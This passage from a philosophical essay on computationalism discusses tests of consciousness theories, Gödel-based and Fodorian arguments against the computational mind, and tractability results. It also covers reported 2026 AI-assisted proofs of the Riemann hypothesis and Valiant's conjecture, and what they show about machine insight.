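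*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which the researchers and supporters of both theories agreed in advance on what would count as failure. Researchers who favoured neither theory then collected and analysed the data. The 256 participants included 120 whose brains were scanned for blood flow, 102 whose brains were scanned for magnetic fields, and 34 epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls.

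Participants looked at faces, objects, letters and meaningless letter-like shapes, each for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds, and watched for a few targets. The pictures were always easy to see. The researchers wanted to know how the brain maintains an experience, and they included pictures that were irrelevant to the task to separate seeing a picture from acting on it.

| Question | Workspace theory predicted | Integrated information theory predicted | What the researchers found |
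|---|---|---|---|
| Where is there information about what people see? | The front of the brain as well as the back | Mainly the back, with nothing to gain by adding the front | Both areas distinguished faces from objects, but only the back reliably distinguished which way a face was turned |
| What happens while a picture is in view? | A burst at the front when it appears and another when it disappears | Activity at the back for as long as it lasts | 25 of 657 electrodes at the back showed lasting activity, and none of 655 at the front showed both bursts as predicted |
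| Which areas synchronise? | The front with areas that recognise faces or objects, briefly | Areas within the back, throughout | Neither pattern on the planned measure, though an extra analysis found brief links with the front |

The missing second burst was the worst result for workspace theory, because people see a blank screen when a picture disappears, and the workspace should have registered that change. Integrated information theory was hurt most by the lack of lasting synchronisation, though only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas that mattered most for that test.

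Neither theory predicted the recordings for the direction in which a face was turned. The electrodes at the back of the brain picked up some information about it, but this faded after half a second, even when the face stayed in view longer, and the electrodes at the front picked up none. The participants presumably still saw which way the face was turned, so neither theory explains how the brain sustained this part of the experience.

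The consortium left the overall verdict to its readers. *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a 2026 paper, concludes that the more important lesson is about the measurements, not the theories. The experiment also could not have settled whether computation is enough for experience because, as Ferrante and colleagues point out, it tested where in the brain each theory locates consciousness, not the computational or mathematical idea at its core. A workspace theorist could respond to unfavorable results by proposing a different location for the workspace.

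Even if the results had fully supported workspace theory, they would not have shown whether the right computation is enough for conscious experience. Every participant had a living human brain, so the study could not separate the computation from the material that carried it out. To do that, researchers would need a system that carried out the same computation in a different material, and an independent way to tell whether it was conscious. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026) describes a plan to test the two theories in monkeys and mice, which also have living brains.

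### Computational thought without computational experience

A person can believe that thinking is computation and experience is not. Seth allows for this position, and credits Piccinini (2023) with the idea that some aspects of the mind could be computational while consciousness is not. He thinks intelligence, unlike experience, is largely a matter of what a system does, so an accurate enough simulation of intelligence may itself be intelligent.

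O'Brien and Opie (1997), in *Cognitive Science and Phenomenal Consciousness*, developed a detailed theory that can support this position, though they offered it as a way for computational theorists to explain experience. They start from a problem for theories that treat a state as conscious because of what the brain does with it. Daniel Dennett, for example, compared consciousness to fame. A state is conscious if it gains enough influence over memory and behaviour, just as someone is famous if enough people know of them. On his view, a pain consists of our reactions to it, but most people think a pain causes those reactions.

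Some theorists try to avoid this by saying that a conscious state only has to be *available* to influence reasoning and action. O'Brien and Opie reply that almost any brain state could become influential if circumstances changed, so availability doesn't distinguish conscious states from unconscious ones.

O'Brien and Opie identify experience with the stable patterns of activity in a connectionist network, whatever effects those patterns have. The patterns are vehicles of meaning, as ink is the vehicle of a written word. The network stores what it has learned in the strengths of its connections. These strengths affect all its processing but are not patterns of activity, so O'Brien and Opie hold that this knowledge is not conscious. On this view, a pain can cause a wince, because the pain is a pattern that has effects.

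Classical computationalists must accept that many explicit symbols are unconscious. Someone who decides to take an umbrella relies on many beliefs that she is not aware of at the time, and on the classical view these beliefs can affect one another only as explicit symbols.

The masked priming experiments are the main difficulty for O'Brien and Opie, because the results suggest that the brain explicitly represents numbers that people report not seeing. O'Brien and Opie doubted the methods of earlier experiments of this kind, but the evidence has improved since. They could still answer that the number appears too briefly for the network to settle into a stable pattern.

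If they are right, the same computation could occur with or without experience. Experience would depend on what the vehicles are, so a computer that calculated a network's behaviour one number at a time might contain no such patterns. It could still reason as we do, and it would conclude "I am in pain" by the same steps and be wrong. So anyone who separates thought from experience in this way has to accept the kind of mistake that Chalmers thought incredible in Joe. That is a real objection, but it may be weaker for a machine with no experience at all than for Joe, who has experiences and is wrong about them.

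### Whether a simulated brain would be conscious

Searle replied to people who expected a simulated brain to be conscious that a simulated storm leaves nobody wet, and Seth makes the same point. Some philosophers ask whether the storm would feel wet to a simulated person inside the simulation. Seth answers that this assumes computation is enough for feeling anything, which is what they need to prove. But like the comparison with the simulated stomach, the storm comparison works only if experience is more like rain than like arithmetic.

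Kanai and Ma try to replace the comparison with the more exact question of whether a computer simulates a brain or intrinsically realises its computation. In their terms, a computer simulates a brain if an observer can interpret the computer's states as standing for the brain's. It intrinsically realises the brain's computation only if it implements that computation and the states involved affect how the machine itself behaves.

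In earlier work, Kanai and Ma defined a system's state by the outputs the system would give from that state for any future inputs. That definition cannot distinguish the painted wheel from a lookup table that always gives the same answers. They think experience may depend on the difference, so their new definition also includes how the system's inner parts would respond if someone interfered with them.

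Their main result is that if experience depends only on this inner organisation, then anything that realises the organisation has the experience, even if people call it a simulation. They do not claim that existing computers realise it. A critic can still deny that experience depends only on this organisation, but has to name something relevant that the simulation lacks, and calling it a simulation is not enough. Integrated information theorists point to the physical wiring, and Seth points to the way living cells maintain themselves.

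### A working assumption

Researchers who want to assess actual machines often assume computational functionalism. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues did so openly in a 2023 review of whether AI systems could be conscious. They considered only theories compatible with it and stated that their conclusions depend on it. This is a reasonable way to find out what would follow if the view were true, but Seth objects that people who keep making an assumption tend to stop examining it.

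Chandaria and colleagues have calculated how much the probability that a system is conscious depends on assumptions of this kind. In their model, the user assigns a probability to each of four views, that experience depends on behaviour, on computation, on physical causal structure, or on being a living organism, and then adds evidence about a particular system. For current language models, the resulting probability of consciousness ranged from less than 0.01 to about 0.8. Chandaria and colleagues warn that this range illustrates how sensitive the result is to the assumptions and is not an estimate of the probability itself.

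## Whether minds do anything that no computer could do

Someone who doubts that computers could have experiences may still expect them to reason as well as people do. Other critics argue that people can do some particular thing that no computer could, and conclude that thinking is not computation. The most famous argument of this kind relies on a theorem about the limits of mathematical proof.

### Gödel's theorem

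A formal system is a set of axioms together with rules of inference that depend only on the form of sentences, so a machine can check its proofs. The system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and that sentence's denial. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that every consistent system with enough arithmetic in it is incomplete, meaning that it can neither prove nor disprove some of the sentences in its own language. (He assumed slightly more than consistency, and Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936.)

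Gödel found a way to code sentences and proofs as numbers, so that some sentences about numbers are also about proofs. For any such system F, he could write a sentence G that is true exactly when F does not prove G. Then:

1. Suppose F proves G. F can confirm by arithmetic that this proof exists, so it also proves "F proves G", which amounts to the denial of G. F is therefore inconsistent.
2. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G.
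3. So if F is consistent, G is true.

The philosopher John Lucas used this to argue against computationalism in "Minds, Machines and Gödel" (1961). The mathematical sentences that a machine can prove are the theorems of some formal system. If someone proposes a machine as a model of Lucas's mind, Lucas can go through the three steps and see that the machine's Gödel sentence is true, though the machine cannot prove it. A programmer could add the sentence as an axiom, but the improved machine would have a new Gödel sentence, which Lucas could also see was true. The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). He concluded that mathematical insight depends on a physical process that no computer could simulate, and he expected a future theory of quantum gravity to describe it.

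The gap is in the third step. The reasoning establishes only that G is true if F is consistent. A machine can follow the same steps, and F itself can prove this conditional. Gödel also showed that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency. To do better than the machine, Lucas would have to know that F is consistent, but F is supposed to match everything he can prove. Hilary Putnam made this objection in 1960, a year before Lucas's paper appeared.

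People are not especially good at recognising consistency. Frege spent years on a set of axioms for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them. Mathematicians now use a programming language called Lean to write proofs that a computer can check, but bugs in Lean once allowed proofs that 0 = 1, as the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

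Newer checkers illustrate Putnam's point. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two of them come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof. But this proof is "relative to set theory", the usual foundation of mathematics, so it amounts to another conditional. Mathematicians trust set theory largely because a century of work has turned up no contradiction in it, and a machine could treat that record as evidence too.

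Lucas replied that people do contradict themselves but treat contradictions as malfunctions and correct them, whereas an inconsistent formal system proves every sentence. Yet a programmer can build a machine that withdraws one of its claims when it finds a contradiction. Miłkowski argues in *Objections to Computationalism. A Short Survey* that Lucas's case either requires mathematical certainty that human reasoning is consistent, which nobody can have, or simply assumes consistency, although people contradict themselves all the time.

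Penrose offered a subtler version in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). Suppose my mathematical abilities are exactly those of the formal system F. Since I know my own methods are sound, I know F is sound, and so is F with the added axiom "I am F". I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of this larger system is true. I reached that conclusion using only my own methods and the assumption that I am F, so the larger system should be able to prove it too. But a sound system cannot prove its own Gödel sentence, so I am not F.

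Chalmers replied in 1995 that the problem is the premise that a thinker knows its own methods are sound. He argued that this premise leads to a contradiction even if the thinker is not a computer, so it should be rejected. That seems right, and the premise is easy to give up, since nobody should be certain of never making a mistake.

In 1962 the philosopher C. H. Whiteley showed more simply that such limits apply to people too, using the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself, though the rest of us can see that it is true. At most, Gödel's theorem implies that if a person is a consistent machine, she cannot prove which one she is. Paul Benacerraf drew roughly this conclusion in 1967, and a computationalist has no reason to reject it.

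### Fodor on finding the best explanation

Fodor himself raised a more serious objection. Suppose you press a switch and the lamp stays off. The best explanation is probably a dead bulb. If you notice that the fridge has gone quiet, a power cut becomes more likely. If you then remember unplugging the fridge to clean it, a dead bulb is again the better explanation. A memory of cleaning has no obvious connection to lamps, and almost any other belief could have mattered in the right circumstances.

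In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), Fodor argued that perception avoids this problem because it relies on modules, special-purpose systems that use only a limited stock of information. Two lines in a visual illusion still look unequal after you have measured them and found them equal, so the system that judges their length does not use that knowledge. Deciding what to believe is different, because any belief can bear on any other. Fodor added that people judge an explanation by how well it fits everything else they believe and how simple it makes their beliefs as a whole.

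Jerry Fodor's *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000) argues against classical computationalism. The rules of a classical computation apply to symbols according to their form, but whether a thought makes a plan simpler or more complicated depends on the rest of the plan. The news that there will be no wind tomorrow is a serious complication if you meant to sail to Chicago and no complication if you meant to drive. The sentence has the same form in both cases, so a rule that applies to the sentence alone would treat them the same way. A computer could process the sentence along with everything else the person believes, but Fodor thought this would take far too long.

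The complaint about form is weaker than the complaint about time. Whether a string contains an odd number of 1s depends on the whole string, since changing any digit reverses the answer, but the parity checker finds the answer by reading one digit at a time. In *The Language of Thought* (2011), Susan Schneider gives a reply of this sort, which she first developed with Kirk Ludwig. A machine can work through a large body of beliefs in stages and combine the results, so it can detect a property of the whole without a rule that takes in the whole at once.

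The amount of work is still a problem. A million beliefs form about 500 billion pairs, so checking every pair for its bearing on the lamp would take about 16 years at a thousand pairs a second.

Peter Carruthers, in papers and a 2006 book, denies that people search their knowledge so thoroughly. He distinguishes a system that can never consult certain information from one that could consult anything but looks at only a little at a time. He thinks the mind contains many systems of the second sort, which rely on quick rules and stop early. In a well-known example of such a rule, Daniel Goldstein and Gerd Gigerenzer reported asking American and German students whether San Diego or San Antonio had more inhabitants. About 62% of the Americans correctly chose San Diego. All of the Germans did, and many of them had never heard of San Antonio and picked the name they recognised.

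Steven Pinker replied in 2005 that Fodor had modeled ordinary thinking on science. Scientists may weigh evidence from any field, but they do it over decades and in large numbers, with institutions to correct them, while one person's guess about a lamp is much rougher. He also pointed out that computation includes networks in which many weak constraints interact until the network reaches a stable state. Memory can work similarly, so that thinking of the lamp brings electricity to mind without a search through beliefs about cats.

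Fodor had anticipated the appeal to quick rules. He objected that choosing the right rule for a situation is itself an inference to the best explanation. But habit can select a rule without any inference, though it will sometimes select the wrong one, as people do. The replies therefore make it plausible that computation could produce reasoning as good as ours, but none of them explains in detail how a brain finds the relevant belief so quickly. Schneider looks to global workspace theory for part of the answer. A workspace would explain how a relevant fact spreads through the brain once it has won the competition to enter the workspace, but the theory must also explain why relevant facts tend to win.

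### Thinking in the time available

Fodor's worry about time applies to much simpler tasks than explaining things. Suppose that your beliefs connect 100 simple statements, such as "the lamp is on" and "the cat is out", using words like "and", "or" and "if". The beliefs are consistent if at least one way of making the simple statements true or false makes all the beliefs true together. The obvious way to check is to list every combination, and each extra statement doubles the list:

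| Simple statements | Combinations | Time at a trillion combinations a second |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | a billionth of a second |
| 40 | 1.1 × 10^12 | 1.1 seconds |
| 60 | 1.2 × 10^18 | 13 days |
| 80 | 1.2 × 10^24 | 38,000 years |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10^30 | 40 billion years |

Using a brain instead of a computer wouldn't help. If each of its 10^14 connections checked 100 combinations a second, the last row would still take about 4 million years.

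Cleverer methods are often much faster. Engineers who verify computer chips routinely check statements with a very large number of variables, because the statements they meet in practice have a structure that a program can exploit. Nobody has found a method that is fast in every case. If one exists, then P = NP, meaning a computer could quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, but nobody had proved it as of late November 2026.

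OpenAI and Anthropic recently refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implied that in the worst case the time needed for consistency checking grows exponentially, as it does with the table. Some methods are therefore much faster than the table on large enough problems, but they could still be far too slow to use. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reports lowering his confidence that P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% after the refutation, and later raising it to 96%.

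In 2008 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij argued for a constraint on psychological theories that she called the tractable cognition thesis. People have limited time and limited brains, so their minds can compute only functions that a system with those limits could compute. If a theory implies that people check all their beliefs for consistency whenever they learn something new, and no method could do this in time, the theory is wrong about what people do.

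That doesn't refute the claim that minds compute. The thesis applies at the first of Marr's levels, where a theory specifies which function the mind computes, and it rules out many candidate functions before any experiment. Abandoning computation wouldn't remove the constraint, because a theory that treats the mind as a dynamical system also has to explain how a brain gets its answer in half a second.

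A problem is commonly called tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size, as when doubling the size multiplies the time by eight. Van Rooij argued that this standard is too strict, because a method can be practical if the time grows explosively with only one part of the problem and that part is usually small. Suppose that settling 10 of the 100 statements lets you work out the other 90 one by one. You then need to try only 2^10 combinations and work out 90 answers for each, which is about 92,000 steps instead of 10^30. If human thinking is limited to methods like this, people should do well when the critical part is small and have trouble when it grows.

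Averaging estimates from sight and touch takes only a few multiplications, but Johan Kwisthout, Todd Wareham and van Rooij showed in 2011 that for Bayesian inference in general, even finding a good approximation is intractable. Psychologists often say that people avoid hard computations by approximating, but a Bayesian modeller who says this still has to specify which restricted cases people deal with and show that these are easy.

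### Whether anyone could build a human-like machine

In 2024 van Rooij, Olivia Guest and colleagues applied the same mathematics to artificial intelligence in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer who has perfect data about human behaviour, may use any learning method, and wants to produce a program that behaves as people do. The program has to be only slightly better than chance at producing behaviour a person might produce in a given situation. They prove that no method can produce such a program efficiently in general, because anyone with such a method could use it to solve problems that computer scientists consider intractable.

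They concluded that making human-like AI by learning from data is infeasible in practice, and that existing systems are at best "decoys". Their paper still defends computationalism, the view that thinking is computation. They want psychologists to use AI to test whether an explanation of thinking could work, and to stop treating the systems themselves as minds.

Michael Guerzhoy replied the same year that the proof relies on an unjustified assumption about the behaviour to be learned. The theorem concerns a method that would work for any pattern of behaviour. Some possible creatures would answer questions according to a secret cipher, and learning to imitate them from examples would require cracking the cipher. Human behaviour could be much easier to learn than the hardest patterns. Guerzhoy also noted that a real learning system has built-in tendencies to find some patterns before others,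 and that a proof would have to account for these tendencies and define "human-like" precisely.

This criticism succeeds because a set of problems can be intractable as a whole and still contain many easy ones, as the chip engineers' experience shows. Van Rooij and colleagues could fairly answer that nobody has identified the feature of human behaviour that would make it easy to learn. But they have to show that human behaviour isn't one of the easy cases if they want to turn a theorem about patterns in general into a prediction about engineers. Children's learning isn't decisive evidence against them, since a child starts with a brain shaped by evolution, and evolution never had to match a given target.

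### Dreyfus on skill and insight

Hubert Dreyfus had predicted failure on different grounds. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he argued that skilled people do not follow rules, even unconscious ones. A beginner at chess counts through possible moves, but a master sees at once that one part of the board matters. Dreyfus thought this sense of what matters comes from having a body, needs and a place in a shared world, and that no list of facts and rules could replace it.

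Miłkowski describes the general pattern of argument as saying that people do something computers will never do, so computationalism is false. He thinks it is hard to take the claim about computers seriously without a formal proof, and he uses chess as an example of how such claims go wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the best Go players in 2016.

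Dreyfus could say that Deep Blue won by brute-force search, examining millions of positions a second. That reply doesn't work for AlphaGo, which learned to recognise promising moves before it searched. But nobody gave AlphaGo rules for recognising them, and Dreyfus's objection was to programs built from such rules. He had allowed that neural networks might escape the objection if they came to generalise as people do. Ordinary computers run these networks, so his objection is stronger against classical programs than against computation in general.

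Mathematical discovery was one of the last areas where people could plausibly claim that computers lack insight. In 1956 Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's Logic Theorist proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in Bertrand Russell and Alfred North Whitehead's *Principia Mathematica*, and one of its proofs was simpler than theirs. Such programs remained far behind good mathematicians for decades, and then progress became very fast. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* reported that the company's language model Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that limits how far the number of primes below a given number can stray from a simple estimate.

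On 20 November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. Within a day dozens of people had compiled it, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several separate checkers had accepted it. The Lean and Mathlib communities then certified the result. According to a comment quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), forecasters had expected a solution in about 2035.

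According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the work, starting with an easier version of the problem and then moving to one in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He says Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end, but because he guided the work, this proof alone doesn't show that a computer can do all of the thinking.

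A result from three days later comes closer. The permanent of a square table of numbers is a sum much like the determinant. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a 20-by-20 table, each sum has about 2.4 × 10^18 terms. The determinant's minus signs let terms cancel, so a standard method finds it in about 5,000 steps. In 1979 Leslie Valiant conjectured that there is no comparably fast method for the permanent, a conjecture known as VP ≠ VNP.

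Anthropic and OpenAI published separate proofs of Valiant's conjecture on the same day. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of additions and multiplications for an n-by-n table must grow at least as fast as exp(c(log n)^(4/3)) for some positive constant c, which eventually exceeds every fixed power of n. *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that an internal research version of Claude found that proof, wrote the paper and translated the argument into Lean, so a computer has proved a theorem about what computers cannot feasibly do.

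No one doubted that a computer could find such proofs in principle, because a program that lists every possible string of symbols, shortest first, and checks each one will eventually reach any proof that exists. For all but short proofs, though, it would run out of time, like the method in the table. The 2026 results show that a computer can find proofs of this difficulty within weeks or months, so physical computation can do the task in practice. That defeats the claim that mathematical insight must involve something beyond computation. Penrose could reply that these systems were used within accepted axioms and never judged a new axiom to be true. But most human mathematics is also done within accepted axioms, so the kind of insight he needs is much rarer than the kind he started with.

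### Whether people do it that way

A computer that proves the same theorem as a person shows only weak equivalence, in Fodor's terms, because its output matches but its process may not. The unusual form of some of these proofs suggests that the process differs. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that when Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the Riemann proof, it passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Aaronson expects that mathematicians will need years to reconstruct the proof's ideas.

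The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had a similar reaction to OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many problems. She had worked towards a proof for much of her career. In messages reproduced by Aaronson (2026) in *Shtetl-Optimized*, she says that the proof introduces a bizarre new code by a recursive construction, "some alien craziness", and that she still suspects a more natural proof exists.

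This evidence is suggestive but not strong. A written proof gives the result of a search without showing the search, and people also publish arguments in a form that hides how they found them. Training a model to satisfy a proof checker does little to reward clear writing, however the model reasons. To compare the processes, researchers would have to study what psychologists study, such as which problems take longer and which mistakes occur.
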